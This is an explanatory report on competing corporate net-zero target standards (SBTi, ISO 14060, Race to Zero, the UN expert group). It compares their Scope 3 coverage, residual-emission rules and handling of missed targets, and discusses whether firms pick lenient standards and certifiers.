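# Competing Climate-Target Standards and Firms' Choice of Lenient Certifiers

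## Net-zero targets and how firms choose who approves them

A corporate net-zero target is a company's public promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions close to zero by a stated year, usually 2050 or earlier, and to balance the rest by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Thousands of companies have set one since 2020. No single authority decides what a target must contain. Charities, UN bodies and standards organisations each publish rules, and a company can often choose which rules to follow and who checks its target against them.

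Critics of this arrangement expect firms to choose lenient rules and lenient examiners, which would lower standards across the system. Others expect competing rule-writers to push each other to raise their standards, or firms to choose standards that match their ambition. Still others think competition matters less than who chooses and pays the examiner. The same dispute exists over forest certification, pollution audits, vehicle inspection and credit ratings, and it has returned with US bills that would license private bodies to assess how AI developers manage risk.

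### What a target consists of

A firm starts with an inventory, a count of its emissions over one year in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the dominant accounting standard, divides these emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the firm's own emissions, from its furnaces and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. Scope 3 makes up the bulk of most organisations' emissions, according to *A systematic review of the voluntary governance landscape* (Becker, McGivern and colleagues, 2026), which compared 36 documents on how organisations should reach net zero.

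A hypothetical furniture maker emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2025, of which 5,000 were in Scope 1, 10,000 in Scope 2 and 85,000 in Scope 3. A target that covers only Scopes 1 and 2 would leave out 85% of its emissions.

The base year is the year against which a firm measures its cuts. If the furniture maker emitted 120,000 tonnes in 2019, a 30% cut from 2019 brings it down to 84,000 tonnes, while a 30% cut from 2025 brings it down to 70,000. Becker and colleagues identify the choice of base year as a loophole, because a firm can pick a high-emitting year to make its later cuts look larger. They found that 68% of the documents require a base year, and that just over half of those give no guidance on choosing one.

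An interim target, which falls due before the net-zero date, matters because warming depends on the total emissions that accumulate in the air. If the furniture maker cuts its annual emissions in a straight line from 100,000 tonnes in 2025 to 10,000 in 2050, its interim target for 2030 would be an 18% cut, and it would emit about 1.4 million tonnes over the whole period. If it does nothing until 2045 and then cuts quickly to the same end point, it would emit about 2.3 million.

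The last 10,000 tonnes in the example are residual emissions. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a UK charity that writes climate-target rules for companies. Its glossary, *Key Terms*, defines residual emissions as those that remain at the net-zero date after a firm has taken every available measure included in the relevant emissions pathway. A standard's strictness depends in large part on how much it lets firms count as residual, since a larger allowance leaves a firm less to cut.

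The rules for the remaining emissions distinguish offsetting from removals. A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of emissions that a project somewhere has avoided, reduced or removed. A firm that offsets buys credits and subtracts them from its own total. Suppose the furniture maker pays a landowner not to clear a forest. The furniture maker still emits its own tonne, and its claim to have offset it depends on a guess about what the landowner would otherwise have done. A removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, so it can cancel a tonne that the firm has emitted, provided the storage lasts. The two overlap because a firm can buy removals as credits. In its guidance on a draft net-zero standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says that an organisation may use credits to call itself "carbon neutral" while it goes on emitting, but for "net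 zero" it must first cut down to its residual emissions and then balance those with removals.

### Four sets of rules

SBTi published the first version of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard in October 2021. On 11 June 2026 it released a full revision, *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), which takes effect in February 2027. More than 11,000 companies have had targets approved through SBTi's system.

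Race to Zero is a UN-backed campaign that began in 2020. Its most demanding criteria, *Starting Line and Leadership Practices 3.0* (2022), took effect for new applicants in June 2022. They work as a meta-standard. Under the process in Race to Zero's *Minimum Criteria*, an expert group reviews the networks and initiatives that sign firms up, and considers individual firms only in exceptional cases. Trellis' *The campaign that kick-started the net zero movement is shifting focus* reported in August 2026 that the campaign's leaders are winding it down.

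ISO, a federation of more than 170 national standards bodies, issued its Net Zero Guidelines in 2022. It is turning them into a standard, ISO 14060, so that firms can have their compliance checked. It opened the draft to a 12-week public consultation on 17 June 2026 (ISO, 2026).

A UN expert group published its recommendations, *Integrity Matters*, at the COP27 climate summit in November 2022. The Secretary-General endorsed them and asked voluntary net-zero initiatives to abide by them, according to a joint statement from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2023) and the UN's climate champions. The recommendations are addressed as much to the people who write standards as to firms.

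Sources differ on whether these standards are rivals. Becker and colleagues describe a "competitive landscape". SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, writes in the foreword to SBTi's Version 2.0 that ISO's standard is complementary and may appeal to companies as they first engage with net zero. A member of both bodies' expert groups, writing in Trellis' *An inside look at how net zero corporate standards are made*, also calls their roles complementary. Either description could prove right, depending on what firms do. An entry-level standard complements a harder one if firms later move on to the harder one. If they stay with the easier standard and present its approval to investors as equivalent, the two are rivals even if the standard-setters didn't intend that.

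### Who writes, who checks and who pays

Five parties take part in an approval. A standard-setter writes the rules. The firm submits its target, and a certifier, usually called a validator in climate work, checks the firm against those rules. An accreditor approves and supervises certifiers. Investors, customers and others rely on the certifier's decision without examining the target themselves. The two main systems fill these roles differently.

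| Role | SBTi | ISO's draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | SBTi | ISO, by a vote of national standards bodies |
| Certifier | SBTi Services, a subsidiary of SBTi | The firm itself, a customer or an outside body, as the firm chooses |
| Accreditor | SBTi, which contracts and oversees validators | National accreditation organisations, for outside bodies |

Firms pay to have their own targets validated. An older price list in SBTi's *SME Terms and Conditions* put the standard fee at $9,500 for a near-term or a net-zero target and $14,500 for both, with small firms paying $1,250 to $2,500. SBTi Services also sells a *Readiness Assessment Service*, in which an analyst reviews how ready a company is and discusses its options for setting targets, for a fixed fee based on the company's size. In *A beginner’s guide to target validation*, Cochrane (2026), head of "Customer Experience"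 at SBTi Services, reports customer satisfaction above 80%. That figure covers the companies that submit targets, not investors who may want stricter checks.

Some organizations separate their functions to guard against conflicts of interest. SBTi's *Validation services* describes its validation subsidiary as a distinct legal entity that operates independently of the standard-setter. *Governing climate credibility* (2026), from Oxford's Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, reviewed five standard-setters, including SBTi and ISO, and found that all five keep fundraising structurally separate from technical work. Because that finding concerns standard-setters, it is little evidence about certifiers' relations with the firms that pay them.

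Approval means that a target, as submitted, meets the criteria (validation). Neither SBTi nor its validators check that the emissions data behind the target are accurate (verification). Verification was optional under the first version of the standard. SBTi now requires large companies, and medium-sized ones in rich countries, to obtain at least "limited assurance" of their base-year data, a lighter form of audit, from an independent third party. A firm may therefore be examined by both a validator that SBTi has contracted and a data auditor that the firm hires.

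### Choosing the rules and choosing the examiner

Standard shopping means choosing whichever rival standard is easiest to meet. SBTi's target-setting methods lead to net zero by 2050 at the latest, while ISO's draft lets organisations in some countries adopt their country's later date. If one of those countries aims for net zero in 2060, a manufacturer there could gain ten years by choosing ISO over SBTi.

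Certifier shopping means choosing the certifier expected to be most lenient while keeping the same standard. For example, the same manufacturer, now committed to ISO's rules, might ask three accredited firms for quotes and hire the one with a reputation for not questioning Scope 3 estimates.

Standard shopping and certifier shopping also have different remedies. A common minimum for all standards would limit standard shopping but not certifier shopping. Under SBTi's system, a firm has little chance to shop for a validator because it submits its target to SBTi Services, but it can still shop for the auditor of its data or go to another standard. ISO's draft gives firms much more choice over who does the checking, and even lets them use their own staff. ISO says its neutrality principle forbids it to prescribe who does the checking, but that outsiders are more likely to believe a claim checked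 by an accredited third party.

In either case, outsiders can't easily tell a firm's motive. ISO's working group defends the later dates as fair between rich and poor countries, and a manufacturer might choose them for that reason. Calling the choice shopping requires evidence that the firm could have met the stricter rule but avoided it, or that it wanted the approval without the effort.

### What a race to the bottom would consist of

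People use "race to the bottom" loosely, for almost any disappointing result of competition. In the strict sense, rivals weaken their rules or checks step by step in order to win or keep clients. The charge contains three claims, which can be true or false separately:

- Firms move to the lenient option. They leave the demanding standard or certifier, or never join it, because another is easier.
- Strict bodies then loosen their rules. A standard-setter that is losing clients, or fears it will, rewrites its requirements to hold on to them.
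- Checks weaken while the written rules stay the same. Certifiers that compete for fees approve firms that a careful examiner would turn away.

Membership lists can show whether firms move between standards, but movement alone is not a race to the bottom. If 500 companies left SBTi for an easier standard and SBTi changed nothing, there would be two tiers, and an investor who knew the difference could still tell a strong target from a weak one. Firms that leave may also lose some reputation, because companies, investors and civil society generally treat SBTi's standard as the benchmark of a credible commitment, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

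Showing that strict bodies loosen their rules because of rivals requires successive versions of a standard and evidence of why it changed. A standard-setter may relax a requirement because it proved unworkable. Starace gives roughly that reason for the changes in SBTi's Version 2.0, saying that companies had set targets in good faith and then met supply chains they could not fully control. To attribute a change to competition, a researcher has to show that fear of losing clients caused it, for instance by finding that the body softened only the clauses on which a rival was more lenient.

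Weaker checks are the hardest change to detect because the written rules stay the same. Cochrane reports that SBTi Services cut its average validation time for larger companies to 47 days, less than half the June 2024 average. In that period, SBTi made only revisions to the standard that it classes as non-substantive. Cochrane credits streamlined and digitised procedures and writes that the requirements are as rigorous as before. That may well be true, but the average time can't confirm it, because good management and less thorough checking would both shorten it. To find out whether the checks had weakened, a second examiner would have to redo a sample of approvals without knowing the first result.

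Weak checking can also develop under a single standard, wherever certifiers depend on the firms they judge.

### Three parts of stringency

All of this assumes that one can tell which option is the lenient one. Research on forest certification divides stringency, or how much a standard demands, into three parts. The first is the range of matters the standard deals with, such as whether it covers Scope 3 emissions or lobbying. The second is how precisely it tells a firm what to do and how much it leaves to the firm's judgement. The third is the performance it requires, such as the size of the emissions cut and the date by which the firm must make it.

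Climate rules tend to cover a broad range of emissions but are less detailed about what firms should do. Becker and colleagues found that 85% of the documents they reviewed advise firms to set Scope 3 targets. Yet more than half do not specify what share of Scope 3 a firm should count, and 41% recommend that targets address the most "material" emissions while leaving each firm to decide what is material. The furniture maker could satisfy such a document by declaring that emissions from its timber suppliers are material and those from its shipping are not. Among the documents that let firms balance some emissions with credits or removals, only 37% limit residual emissions to around 10%. These figures describe the rules in early 2024, before the latest revisions.

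Counting the topics a standard covers can also overstate how strict it is, because some may be covered only by recommendations. SBTi's Version 2.0 covers lobbying this way, so a firm can ignore the recommendation and still win approval.

The parts of a standard can vary independently, so one standard can be stricter than another on one part and laxer on another. ISO's draft requires a firm's long-term target to cover all of Scope 3, whereas SBTi makes a long-term Scope 3 target optional, but SBTi is stricter on the final date. Two versions of one standard can also differ in this way. SBTi's Version 2.0 adds duties to publish a transition plan and to have base-year data assured, but it also gives firms many more ways to set a target. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that similar companies in one sector could end up with targets that outsiders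 struggle to compare, and that some could leave emissions from the use of their products out of near-term targets entirely.

Overall rankings don't show these trade-offs. The *Net Zero Claims Factsheet* (2024) from ECOS, an environmental group that campaigns on standards, ranked the UN recommendations first and judged that neither ISO's guidelines nor SBTi's standard at the time fully met them. That may be a fair judgement of ambition, but firms cannot submit targets to the UN expert group for approval, so it is not an option for a firm choosing a certifier.

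## What the four sets of net-zero rules require

SBTi, ISO, Race to Zero and the UN expert group agree that a firm with a net-zero target should make deep cuts first and use removals for the emissions that are left. They differ on which emissions the firm must include, how far it must cut and what happens if it fails. The table compares five texts on these points: versions 1.3.1 and 2.0 of SBTi's standard, the draft of ISO 14060, *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), Race to Zero's 2022 criteria, and the UN recommendations. Most entries for the two SBTi versions follow a comparison by NewClimate Institute.

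| | SBTi 1.3.1 | SBTi 2.0 | ISO draft | Race to Zero | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-zero target | Required, by 2050 | Optional | Required, by 2050 or later in some countries | Required, by 2050 | Required, by 2050 |
| Scope 3 | About two-thirds in near-term targets, 90% in long-term ones | Large firms: sources above 5% of total emissions; product use can stay out | All in the long-term target, "significant" sources in interim ones | All | All |
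| Credits count as cuts | No | No | No | Cuts come first; firms must state any use of credits | No |
| Residual emissions | At most 5–10% in most sectors | No maximum | Set by the chosen pathway, then by a feasibility test | Only what is not feasible to cut | Balanced by permanent removals |
| Fossil fuels | No rule | Phase out related revenue | Targets to move away from use and investment, without dates | Phase down and out | No new supply; dated exit from coal |
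| Transition plan | Not required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Who checks | SBTi Services | SBTi Services, plus a data auditor for larger firms | An accredited body, a business partner or the firm | The network through which the firm joined | An independent third party, for reported cuts |
| Missed target | No check on results | Explain, then set new targets | Keep the claim for up to three years, within limits | No fixed tolerance | No fixed tolerance |

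None of the four sets of rules is the strictest on every requirement, though the UN recommendations come closest. Among the sets that firms can get approved under, the most lenient one varies by requirement.

The table omits ISO's 2022 Net Zero Guidelines because they consist of recommendations, which ISO is now rewriting as requirements. The guidelines set 2050 as the latest date for every organisation, and a note in them links that target to Race to Zero's (iTeh Standards, *Net zero guidelines*, 2022). The draft requirements drop the common date and redefine residual emissions, from what remains after a firm has taken all "possible actions" to what remains after all "technically and economically feasible activities". The new definition is less strict, since many possible actions are not economically feasible.

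### The target and its date

Under version 2.0, a firm must set at least two near-term targets, and an overall net-zero target is optional, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. But a firm must also set a long-term Scope 1 target if its near-term Scope 1 target is a cut in emissions per unit of output or a schedule for replacing equipment.

How much this loosens the standard depends on how much a promise about 2050 matters. If the furniture maker from the earlier example plans its cuts on a straight line, its 2030 target is 18% whether or not it also promises net zero, and the managers who sign that target may still be in their jobs then. But a firm with no net-zero target has made no promise about the last cuts, which are usually the most expensive.

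ISO requires a long-term target and interim ones, the first due within five years and the rest no more than ten years apart. But its head of sustainability, Noelia Garcia Nebra, told ESG Dive that ISO 14060 "is not a target-setting standard". She may have meant that ISO leaves much of the method to the firm. The firm picks an emissions pathway that an independent party has developed and other experts have reviewed. If several qualify, it explains its choice. If no independent pathway exists, it may use one from its own industry association that meets the same criteria. ISO recommends, but does not require, that the firm then give extra evidence of the pathway's independence.

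ISO allows later net-zero dates in some countries. If a country has no net-zero date for its firms to adopt, ISO assigns one by the country's World Bank income group. ISO starts from a global budget of about 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, which gives an even chance of keeping peak warming to roughly 1.6°C. It allots a larger share of that budget to firms in emerging economies with later national dates. ISO's working group therefore accounted for the extra emissions, but other firms may not cut enough to make room for them, because no standard-setter controls the total.

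### How much of Scope 3

Version 1.3.1 of SBTi's standard sets the percentage of Scope 3 emissions that targets must cover. Under version 2.0, large companies must instead cover every Scope 3 source that exceeds 5% of their total emissions. ISO includes all of Scope 3 in the long-term target but lets a firm limit its interim targets to "significant" sources. A source is significant if it is large and the firm can influence it. A source that meets only one of those tests is significant if there is a further reason to include it, such as outsourcing, sector guidance or exposure to climate-related risk. Sources that meet neither test are optional.

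The weak point in ISO's draft is that the firm decides what "large" means. Suppose that 50,000 of the furniture maker's 85,000 tonnes of Scope 3 emissions come from timber suppliers, 20,000 from foam made further up the supply chain, 11,000 from hired delivery firms and 4,000 from the disposal of old furniture. SBTi's version 2.0 would cover the first three, or 81,000 tonnes, because each exceeds 5% of the firm's total of 100,000. Under ISO's draft, the timber counts because it is large and the firm buys it under contract, and the deliveries count because the firm has outsourced them. Whether the foam counts depends on where the firm sets the line. If a source is large at 20% of Scope 3, the foam qualifies on size, and it is significant because a carbon tax would raise its price. If the line is 25%, the foam is small as well as remote, and the interim target covers 61,000 tonnes instead of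 81,000. ISO does require the firm to publish the share it has left out and its reasons, so a careful investor could spot the change.

Even for the emissions it covers, version 2.0 doesn't always require a cut in tonnes. A firm can instead promise that a certain share of its direct suppliers will have their own climate targets. The furniture maker could keep that promise while its suppliers' emissions rose. NewClimate Institute found little empirical evidence that such targets work and little guidance on how to set them. Version 2.0 also allows targets for specific changes in a sector, such as the share of electric vehicles a carmaker sells, and the institute prefers these.

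ISO recommends supplier targets too, but only on top of targets for emissions. A Scope 3 target that SBTi approves might therefore fail under ISO's rules. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, conceded that the solutions from ISO and other standard-setters "are not necessarily fully interoperable or compatible" (Sustainability Online, *ISO's Sergio Mujica on the role of international standards*, 2026).

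### A budget for Scope 1

ISO's draft is strictest about a firm's own emissions. A normal target fixes the level of emissions in one future year. The draft also fixes a budget, the total the firm may emit between its base year and its target year.

Suppose two firms each emit 40 million tonnes (Mt) in 2025 and must reach 30 Mt in 2030. The first cuts 2 Mt every year, so it emits 40, 38, 36, 34, 32 and 30 Mt, a total of 210 Mt. The second emits 40 Mt every year through 2029, then closes a plant and emits 30 Mt in 2030, a total of 230 Mt. Both meet an ordinary 2030 target, but if the budget is 210 Mt, only the first meets ISO's requirement. ISO also subtracts the emissions since 2020 from the global budget behind any pathway that begins later, so a late start doesn't give a firm a larger allowance.

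SBTi's version 2.0 gives firms several methods for setting Scope 1 targets, including a straight-line cut in total emissions and a cut in emissions per unit of output. The per-unit method can be a reasonable choice for a growing firm, but it limits total emissions only if output is also limited. A cement maker that halves its emissions per tonne while doubling its output emits as much as before.

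### Credits, certificates and electricity

The standards differ little on carbon credits. SBTi, ISO and the UN recommendations all forbid a firm to count credits towards its reduction targets, though it may still buy them as an extra contribution. ISO requires a firm to set aside some money for climate action and to publish the amount relative to its remaining emissions, but it sets no minimum. SBTi makes such spending voluntary. Under version 2.0, a firm earns the lowest of three levels of recognition by taking responsibility for 1% of its ongoing emissions, and the highest by covering all of them at a price of $80 a tonne.

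The rules on certificates are less settled. A firm can buy a certificate for a tonne of low-carbon steel or aviation fuel without using the steel or fuel, much as it can buy a carbon credit. Version 2.0 lets firms use certificates to support their targets, within limits. It ranks actions in three tiers: changes at the specific plants and suppliers in a firm's value chain, changes among a wider pool of suppliers that the firm probably buys from, and changes across the whole sector. For the two lower tiers, a firm may claim only a "system contribution", which it must keep separate from any claim to have reduced its emissions. NewClimate Institute points out that SBTi's own March 2025 evidence review found limited consensus on whether certificates can support claims about emissions at all. ISO's draft lets firms use certificates for emissions they cannot trace or influence, but they must account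 for the certificates separately and may not treat them as a substitute for cuts.

The rules for electricity show the same split. Firms can count Scope 2 emissions with the location-based method, which uses the local grid's average emissions, or the market-based method, which uses the contracts and certificates they have bought. A factory on a coal-heavy grid that buys wind-power certificates for all its electricity has high emissions by the first method and none by the second. ISO lets firms use the market-based method for interim targets but requires the location-based method for the long-term one, so the factory could meet its interim targets and still miss the long-term one unless the grid became cleaner.

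Version 1.3.1 let firms set a target of 80% renewable electricity by 2025 and 100% by 2030. Version 2.0 replaces this with either a gradual increase in low-carbon electricity, matched to consumption over a year, or a straight-line cut in emissions. Large electricity users must also report how much of their consumption they match hour by hour, which shows whether the clean power was on the grid when they used it. An earlier draft would have phased in compulsory hourly matching for these users, but the final text instead offers optional recognition for it, starting at 50%.

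### What a firm may leave uncut

Version 1.3.1 caps residual emissions at 5 to 10% for most sectors. Version 2.0 still requires firms to neutralise residual emissions but sets no maximum share, so the amount left depends on the pathway and on what counts as an available measure.

Under ISO's rules, a firm first takes its expected residual emissions from the pathway it has chosen. If it later expects to exceed that figure, it must publish a feasibility analysis with a technical and an economic part. The technical part compares the cost of further cuts with the cost of removing the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air. The economic part explains why the firm cannot afford further cuts, and ISO gives an income statement showing losses as an example of evidence. A struggling company could thus justify larger residual emissions than a profitable competitor with identical plants. Cheap removals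 would also weaken the case for cutting. Elsewhere in the same clause, ISO describes residual emissions as those that "literally cannot be eliminated", which is a much stricter test. ISO will have to decide in the final text which test applies.

The rules also differ on how long removed carbon should stay stored. ISO asks for at least 100 years, and where storage may not last that long, a firm can rely on safeguards such as insurance or a reserve of spare credits. Version 2.0 of the SBTi standard requires firms to match long-lived gases such as carbon dioxide with storage that lasts for centuries to millennia. This is stricter than ISO's rule and more precise than version 1.3.1, which called for permanence without defining it.

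Both also call for firms to start on removals before the net-zero date. From 2035, SBTi requires firms to support removals equal to at least 1% of their total emissions, with a tenth of that in long-lived storage. If the furniture maker is on its straight line by then and emits 64,000 tonnes, it has to support 640 tonnes of removals, 64 of them in long-lived storage. ISO requires firms to set milestones much sooner, no later than five years after they set their targets, but it doesn't fix an amount. Its examples of a first milestone include a feasibility study.

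### Fossil fuels

Version 1.3.1 has no rule on phasing out fossil fuels. Version 2.0 requires companies to commit, where relevant, to ending revenue from products and services that involve unabated fossil fuels, meaning fuels burned without capturing the carbon. Because this rule applies to what a company sells, it would bind a maker of gas boilers but not the furniture maker, even if the furniture maker dries its timber in gas-fired kilns.

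ISO's rule would cover the kilns because it requires targets for moving away from "the use of, support for and investment in fossil fuels". However, it sets no date or minimum pace, so a firm could comply with a slow target.

The UN expert group says that a company cannot claim to be net zero while it builds or invests in new fossil-fuel supply, and it calls for an end to coal power by 2030 in rich countries and by 2040 elsewhere. Race to Zero's criteria commit members to phasing down and out unabated fossil fuels, though after a dispute in 2022 the campaign let each member decide how to do this.

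### Four claims and three kinds of checker

SBTi approves targets. ISO's draft instead regulates what a firm may say about itself, in four stages:

| Claim | What the firm needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | A commitment to publish a target and plan | 2 years, with 1 more if the plan is late |
| Transition plan | An emissions inventory, targets and a plan | Up to 5 years |
| Progress | Interim targets met, or remedial action under way | 5 years, renewable |
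| Achievement | Only residual emissions left, all balanced by removals | Renewed every year |

A firm's stage limits what it can claim. A firm with only a transition plan may not suggest that it is already on the path to net zero. A firm that has ever announced a net-zero or carbon-neutral goal has to skip the first stage, so a company with a forgotten pledge from 2020 cannot start over there.

In ISO's illustrative timeline, though, a company can refer to ISO 14060 in its publicity for nine years without having met a target. It makes its first claim in 2027, moves to a transition plan in 2029, needs two extra years to meet its first interim target and makes its first progress claim in 2036. SBTi's approvals also come before any results, but an SBTi-approved firm has to show its targets to an outside body at the outset.

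ISO's draft does not require a firm to have its claim checked by an outside body. ISO announced the draft as the first "independently verifiable" international standard of its kind, and an independent body can check a claim against it, but the firm may instead leave the checking to a business partner or its own staff. Outside certifiers must follow ISO's standards for impartial validation, or others with similar recognition. ISO's suggested wording for public claims includes a line on who did the checking, and firms must disclose how they validated or verified the claim. These details help an investor who reads the report, but probably not a shopper who sees "according to ISO 14060" in an advertisement.

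ISO is less accommodating towards small firms than SBTi. Its annex for small and medium-sized enterprises suggests simpler methods, such as setting a target for only the largest category of Scope 3 emissions, but a firm that relies on them can't claim to conform to the standard. SBTi's version 2.0 has lighter criteria for smaller companies and for some companies in lower-income countries, and a company that meets these criteria can get its targets approved.

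### A missed target under ISO's rules

ISO works through the case of a large firm that misses part of its first interim target. The figures below are ISO's, in millions of tonnes, except for the last column, which compares the firm's actual cut with its planned cut.

| | Base year | Interim target | Actual | Overshoot | Cut delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 40 | 30 | 32 | 7% | 8 of 10 (80%) |
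| Scope 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Scope 3 | 150 | 120 | 142 | 18% | 8 of 30 (27%) |

To stay within the system, the firm must meet three conditions. Its emissions must have fallen in every scope, which they have. It must have carried out its transition plan on schedule, or show that causes beyond its control prevented it from doing so. It must also pay for climate projects to address its excess emissions, which are 2 Mt in Scope 1 and 22 Mt in Scope 3.

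For Scope 1, a firm that overshoots its interim budget must draw up a plan to get back within it by the next interim date and show that it can stay within its total budget to net zero. ISO's example assumes that this firm can. The annual figures are not enough to determine this, because the budget limits total emissions, and a firm that cut early and then stalled at 32 Mt may have emitted less in total than one that reached 30 Mt only in the final year.

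For Scope 3, ISO applies a threshold of 25% above the target. A quarter of 120 is 30, so the limit is 150 Mt. At 142 Mt the firm is inside it. It keeps its progress claim and enters an "adjustment period" of up to three years, during which it must state publicly that it missed its Scope 3 target by 18%. (Strictly, ISO grants the progress claim only to firms that have met their first interim targets, so it is unclear how this firm came to have one.)

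The 18% figure is accurate, but it makes the shortfall look small because ISO calculates it as a share of the emissions that the target allowed. The firm failed to deliver 73% of the Scope 3 cut it had promised.

The 150 Mt limit also equals the firm's base-year emissions. A firm that cut only 1 Mt of a planned 30 Mt would emit 149 Mt and pass. A firm that emitted 151 Mt would fail, but it would already have broken the rule that emissions must fall. In ISO's own example, then, the 25% threshold excludes only firms that this rule already excludes.

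The limit is a quarter above the target. A firm that plans to cut emissions by 20% has a target of 80% of its base-year emissions and a limit of 100%, so it can stay within the limit without cutting at all. A firm that plans to cut by half has a limit of 62.5% and must deliver three-quarters of its planned cut. A firm that plans to cut by 90% must deliver about 97% of it. The wider tolerance for modest early targets may suit firms that are still learning how to reduce their suppliers' emissions, but a firm can also get a wide margin by planning a small cut.

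The other two conditions are the real constraints, but both leave the firm a good deal of discretion. It can match its 24 Mt of excess emissions with projects of equal size, or charge itself a fee per tonne "at a level to be justified by the organization". The bill would be $1.92 billion at $80 a tonne and $120 million at $5. ISO counts only the excess in the target year, so any Scope 3 overshoot in earlier years requires neither projects nor a fee. The firm must also provide verifiable evidence that outside causes delayed its transition plan, but its own staff may verify it.

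A firm that cannot stay within its total Scope 1 budget, or that exceeds the 25% limit, loses the progress claim. If it still meets the three conditions, it can then enter a "remedial period", also of up to three years. It must produce a binding plan with secured funding within 12 months and have the plan's implementation verified every year. A firm gets at most two adjustment or remedial periods, and they cannot be consecutive. Under ISO's draft, a firm that keeps failing must therefore eventually stop using the standard's name.

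### The same firm under SBTi

Under version 2.0, firms pursue their targets on what SBTi calls a "best-efforts basis". They are to use every available means of cutting emissions, deal with obstacles, and report openly on their assumptions and on what they depend on others to do. By the end of each cycle they set new targets, even if their emissions are above target, and so remain in SBTi's system.

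Under SBTi's rule, the firm in ISO's example would report that it emitted 142 Mt against a target of 120, explain what it tried and what stood in the way, and set a new target from there. SBTi's outline of the rule sets no percentage at which the firm would lose its standing. A firm 18% over its target and one 40% over would both be judged on whether they had really done their best. That could be harsher than ISO's rule on a firm that missed narrowly through neglect, and more lenient on one that missed badly because its suppliers' governments never built the power lines. The outcome would depend on how closely the examiner looks into the explanation.

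SBTi would not require the firm to cover its excess emissions, because contributions for ongoing emissions are voluntary. To earn the lowest level of recognition, the firm would have to cover 1% of its 180 Mt total, or 1.8 Mt. ISO would have it address 24 Mt.

The firm might also have missed no target under version 2.0. ISO's example has a Scope 3 target in tonnes, but under version 2.0 the company could have chosen a supplier target instead and met it in full while emitting 142 Mt.

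Even so, version 2.0 is stricter here than version 1.3.1, under which a firm could miss its target without any certifier checking. NewClimate Institute notes that SBTi used to examine targets only before firms acted on them, and will now assess their progress too.

### Which rules a firm can use, and when

SBTi will accept targets under either version 1.3.1 or version 2.0 from the first quarter of 2027 until 31 January 2028, a month later than the end-of-2027 date that NewClimate Institute gives. After that, new submissions must use version 2.0. For about a year, firms can therefore choose the version that suits them and still have SBTi's approval.

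Version 1.3.1 requires a net-zero target and limits residual emissions, so a firm reluctant to promise anything about 2050 would wait for version 2.0. A firm that wants to avoid a transition plan or the fossil-fuel commitment would hurry to use version 1.3.1. SBTi encourages companies to submit under version 1.3.1 in 2026, and one advantage it mentions is that a firm can combine Scopes 1 and 2 in a single target.

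A combined target can let a firm avoid cutting its Scope 1 emissions. The furniture maker emits 5,000 tonnes in Scope 1 and 10,000 in Scope 2. If it promises to cut the combined 15,000 by 40%, to 9,000, it can beat the target by buying renewable electricity for all its sites. That would bring its market-based Scope 2 emissions to zero and its total to 5,000, with no cut in emissions from its furnaces or vehicles. With separate targets, it would have to cut both scopes.

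Near-term targets under version 1.3.1 can run for five to ten years, so investors may see both kinds of approval well into the 2030s. NewClimate Institute warns that this overlap will make it harder to compare approvals, which was not always easy before. It cites the ultra-fast-fashion company Shein, which received approval for its 2030 and 2050 targets under the older version. This puts Shein in the same category as H&M, although the institute considers Shein's strategy much weaker.

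Firms cannot yet use ISO 14060 to make claims. National standards bodies had until 9 September 2026 to vote on the draft. ISO approves a draft if at least two-thirds of the votes from members taking part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The Serbian standards body (ISS) entry, *Net zero aligned organizations*, lists the draft at the "close of voting" stage, dated 10 September, and gives no result.

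The publication date is also unsettled. The software company Zevero expected the final standard in late 2026 or early 2027, while the consultancy Verco, in *ISO 14060*, expected it around May 2027. The later date looks more likely because earlier drafts drew almost 5,000 comments and the committee must address every comment it receives, according to Garcia Nebra in Trellis' *ISO's new net zero standard is here*. If Verco is right, a firm setting a target in the second half of 2027 will be able to choose among SBTi's old rules, SBTi's new rules and ISO's.

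## The case that rival standards lower the bar

Critics who expect the worst from this choice start with the firm's motive. Suppose a company wants its target approved mainly because investors and customers expect it. If either of two approvals would satisfy them, the company has a reason to take the cheaper one. The argument for a race to the bottom rests on four premises:

- Approval is worth something to the firm.
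- A strict rule costs more to meet than a lenient one.
- The people who rely on approvals cannot tell a strict one from a lenient one, or don't act on the difference.
- The certifier depends on fees from the firms it judges.

The first three are enough to lead firms to choose the lenient standard. The fourth explains why the bodies that write the rules or check compliance might then become more lenient too.

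Environmental groups have long made this argument about wood certification. A coalition of them started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to set rules for well-managed forests. A year later, the American timber industry's trade association created a more flexible rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). In *The World Needs Sustainable Forestry*, NRDC, a US environmental group that endorses FSC, accuses SFI of encouraging a race to the bottom. NRDC's *Canada Is Undermining Meaningful Certification* argues that Canadian governments treat the labels as equally good, which discourages companies from choosing FSC and increases the pressure on FSC to weaken its protection of primary forests.

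Others blame the certifiers. Simon Counsell, who was involved in FSC's founding and later became a critic, told the journalist Angeli Mehta that FSC's certifiers compete for paying clients by being lax. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said much the same of credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate. A report from Demos, a US think tank, quotes Senator Charles Schumer comparing this arrangement to "allowing students to pay for their grades".

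### An invented example

In a simple example, the cost of qualifying for a strict label is spread evenly across 100 firms, from 0 to 100. Any label earns a firm 40. If the strict label is the only one, the 40 firms with costs below 40 certify.

Now a second body offers a lenient label that costs each firm half as much, and buyers cannot tell the two labels apart. Either label earns a firm 40, so a firm that would have paid 70 under the strict rule can certify for 35 and come out 5 ahead. All 80 firms that certify choose the lenient rule, including the 40 that used to meet the strict one, so the strict body loses all its clients even though its rules have not changed.

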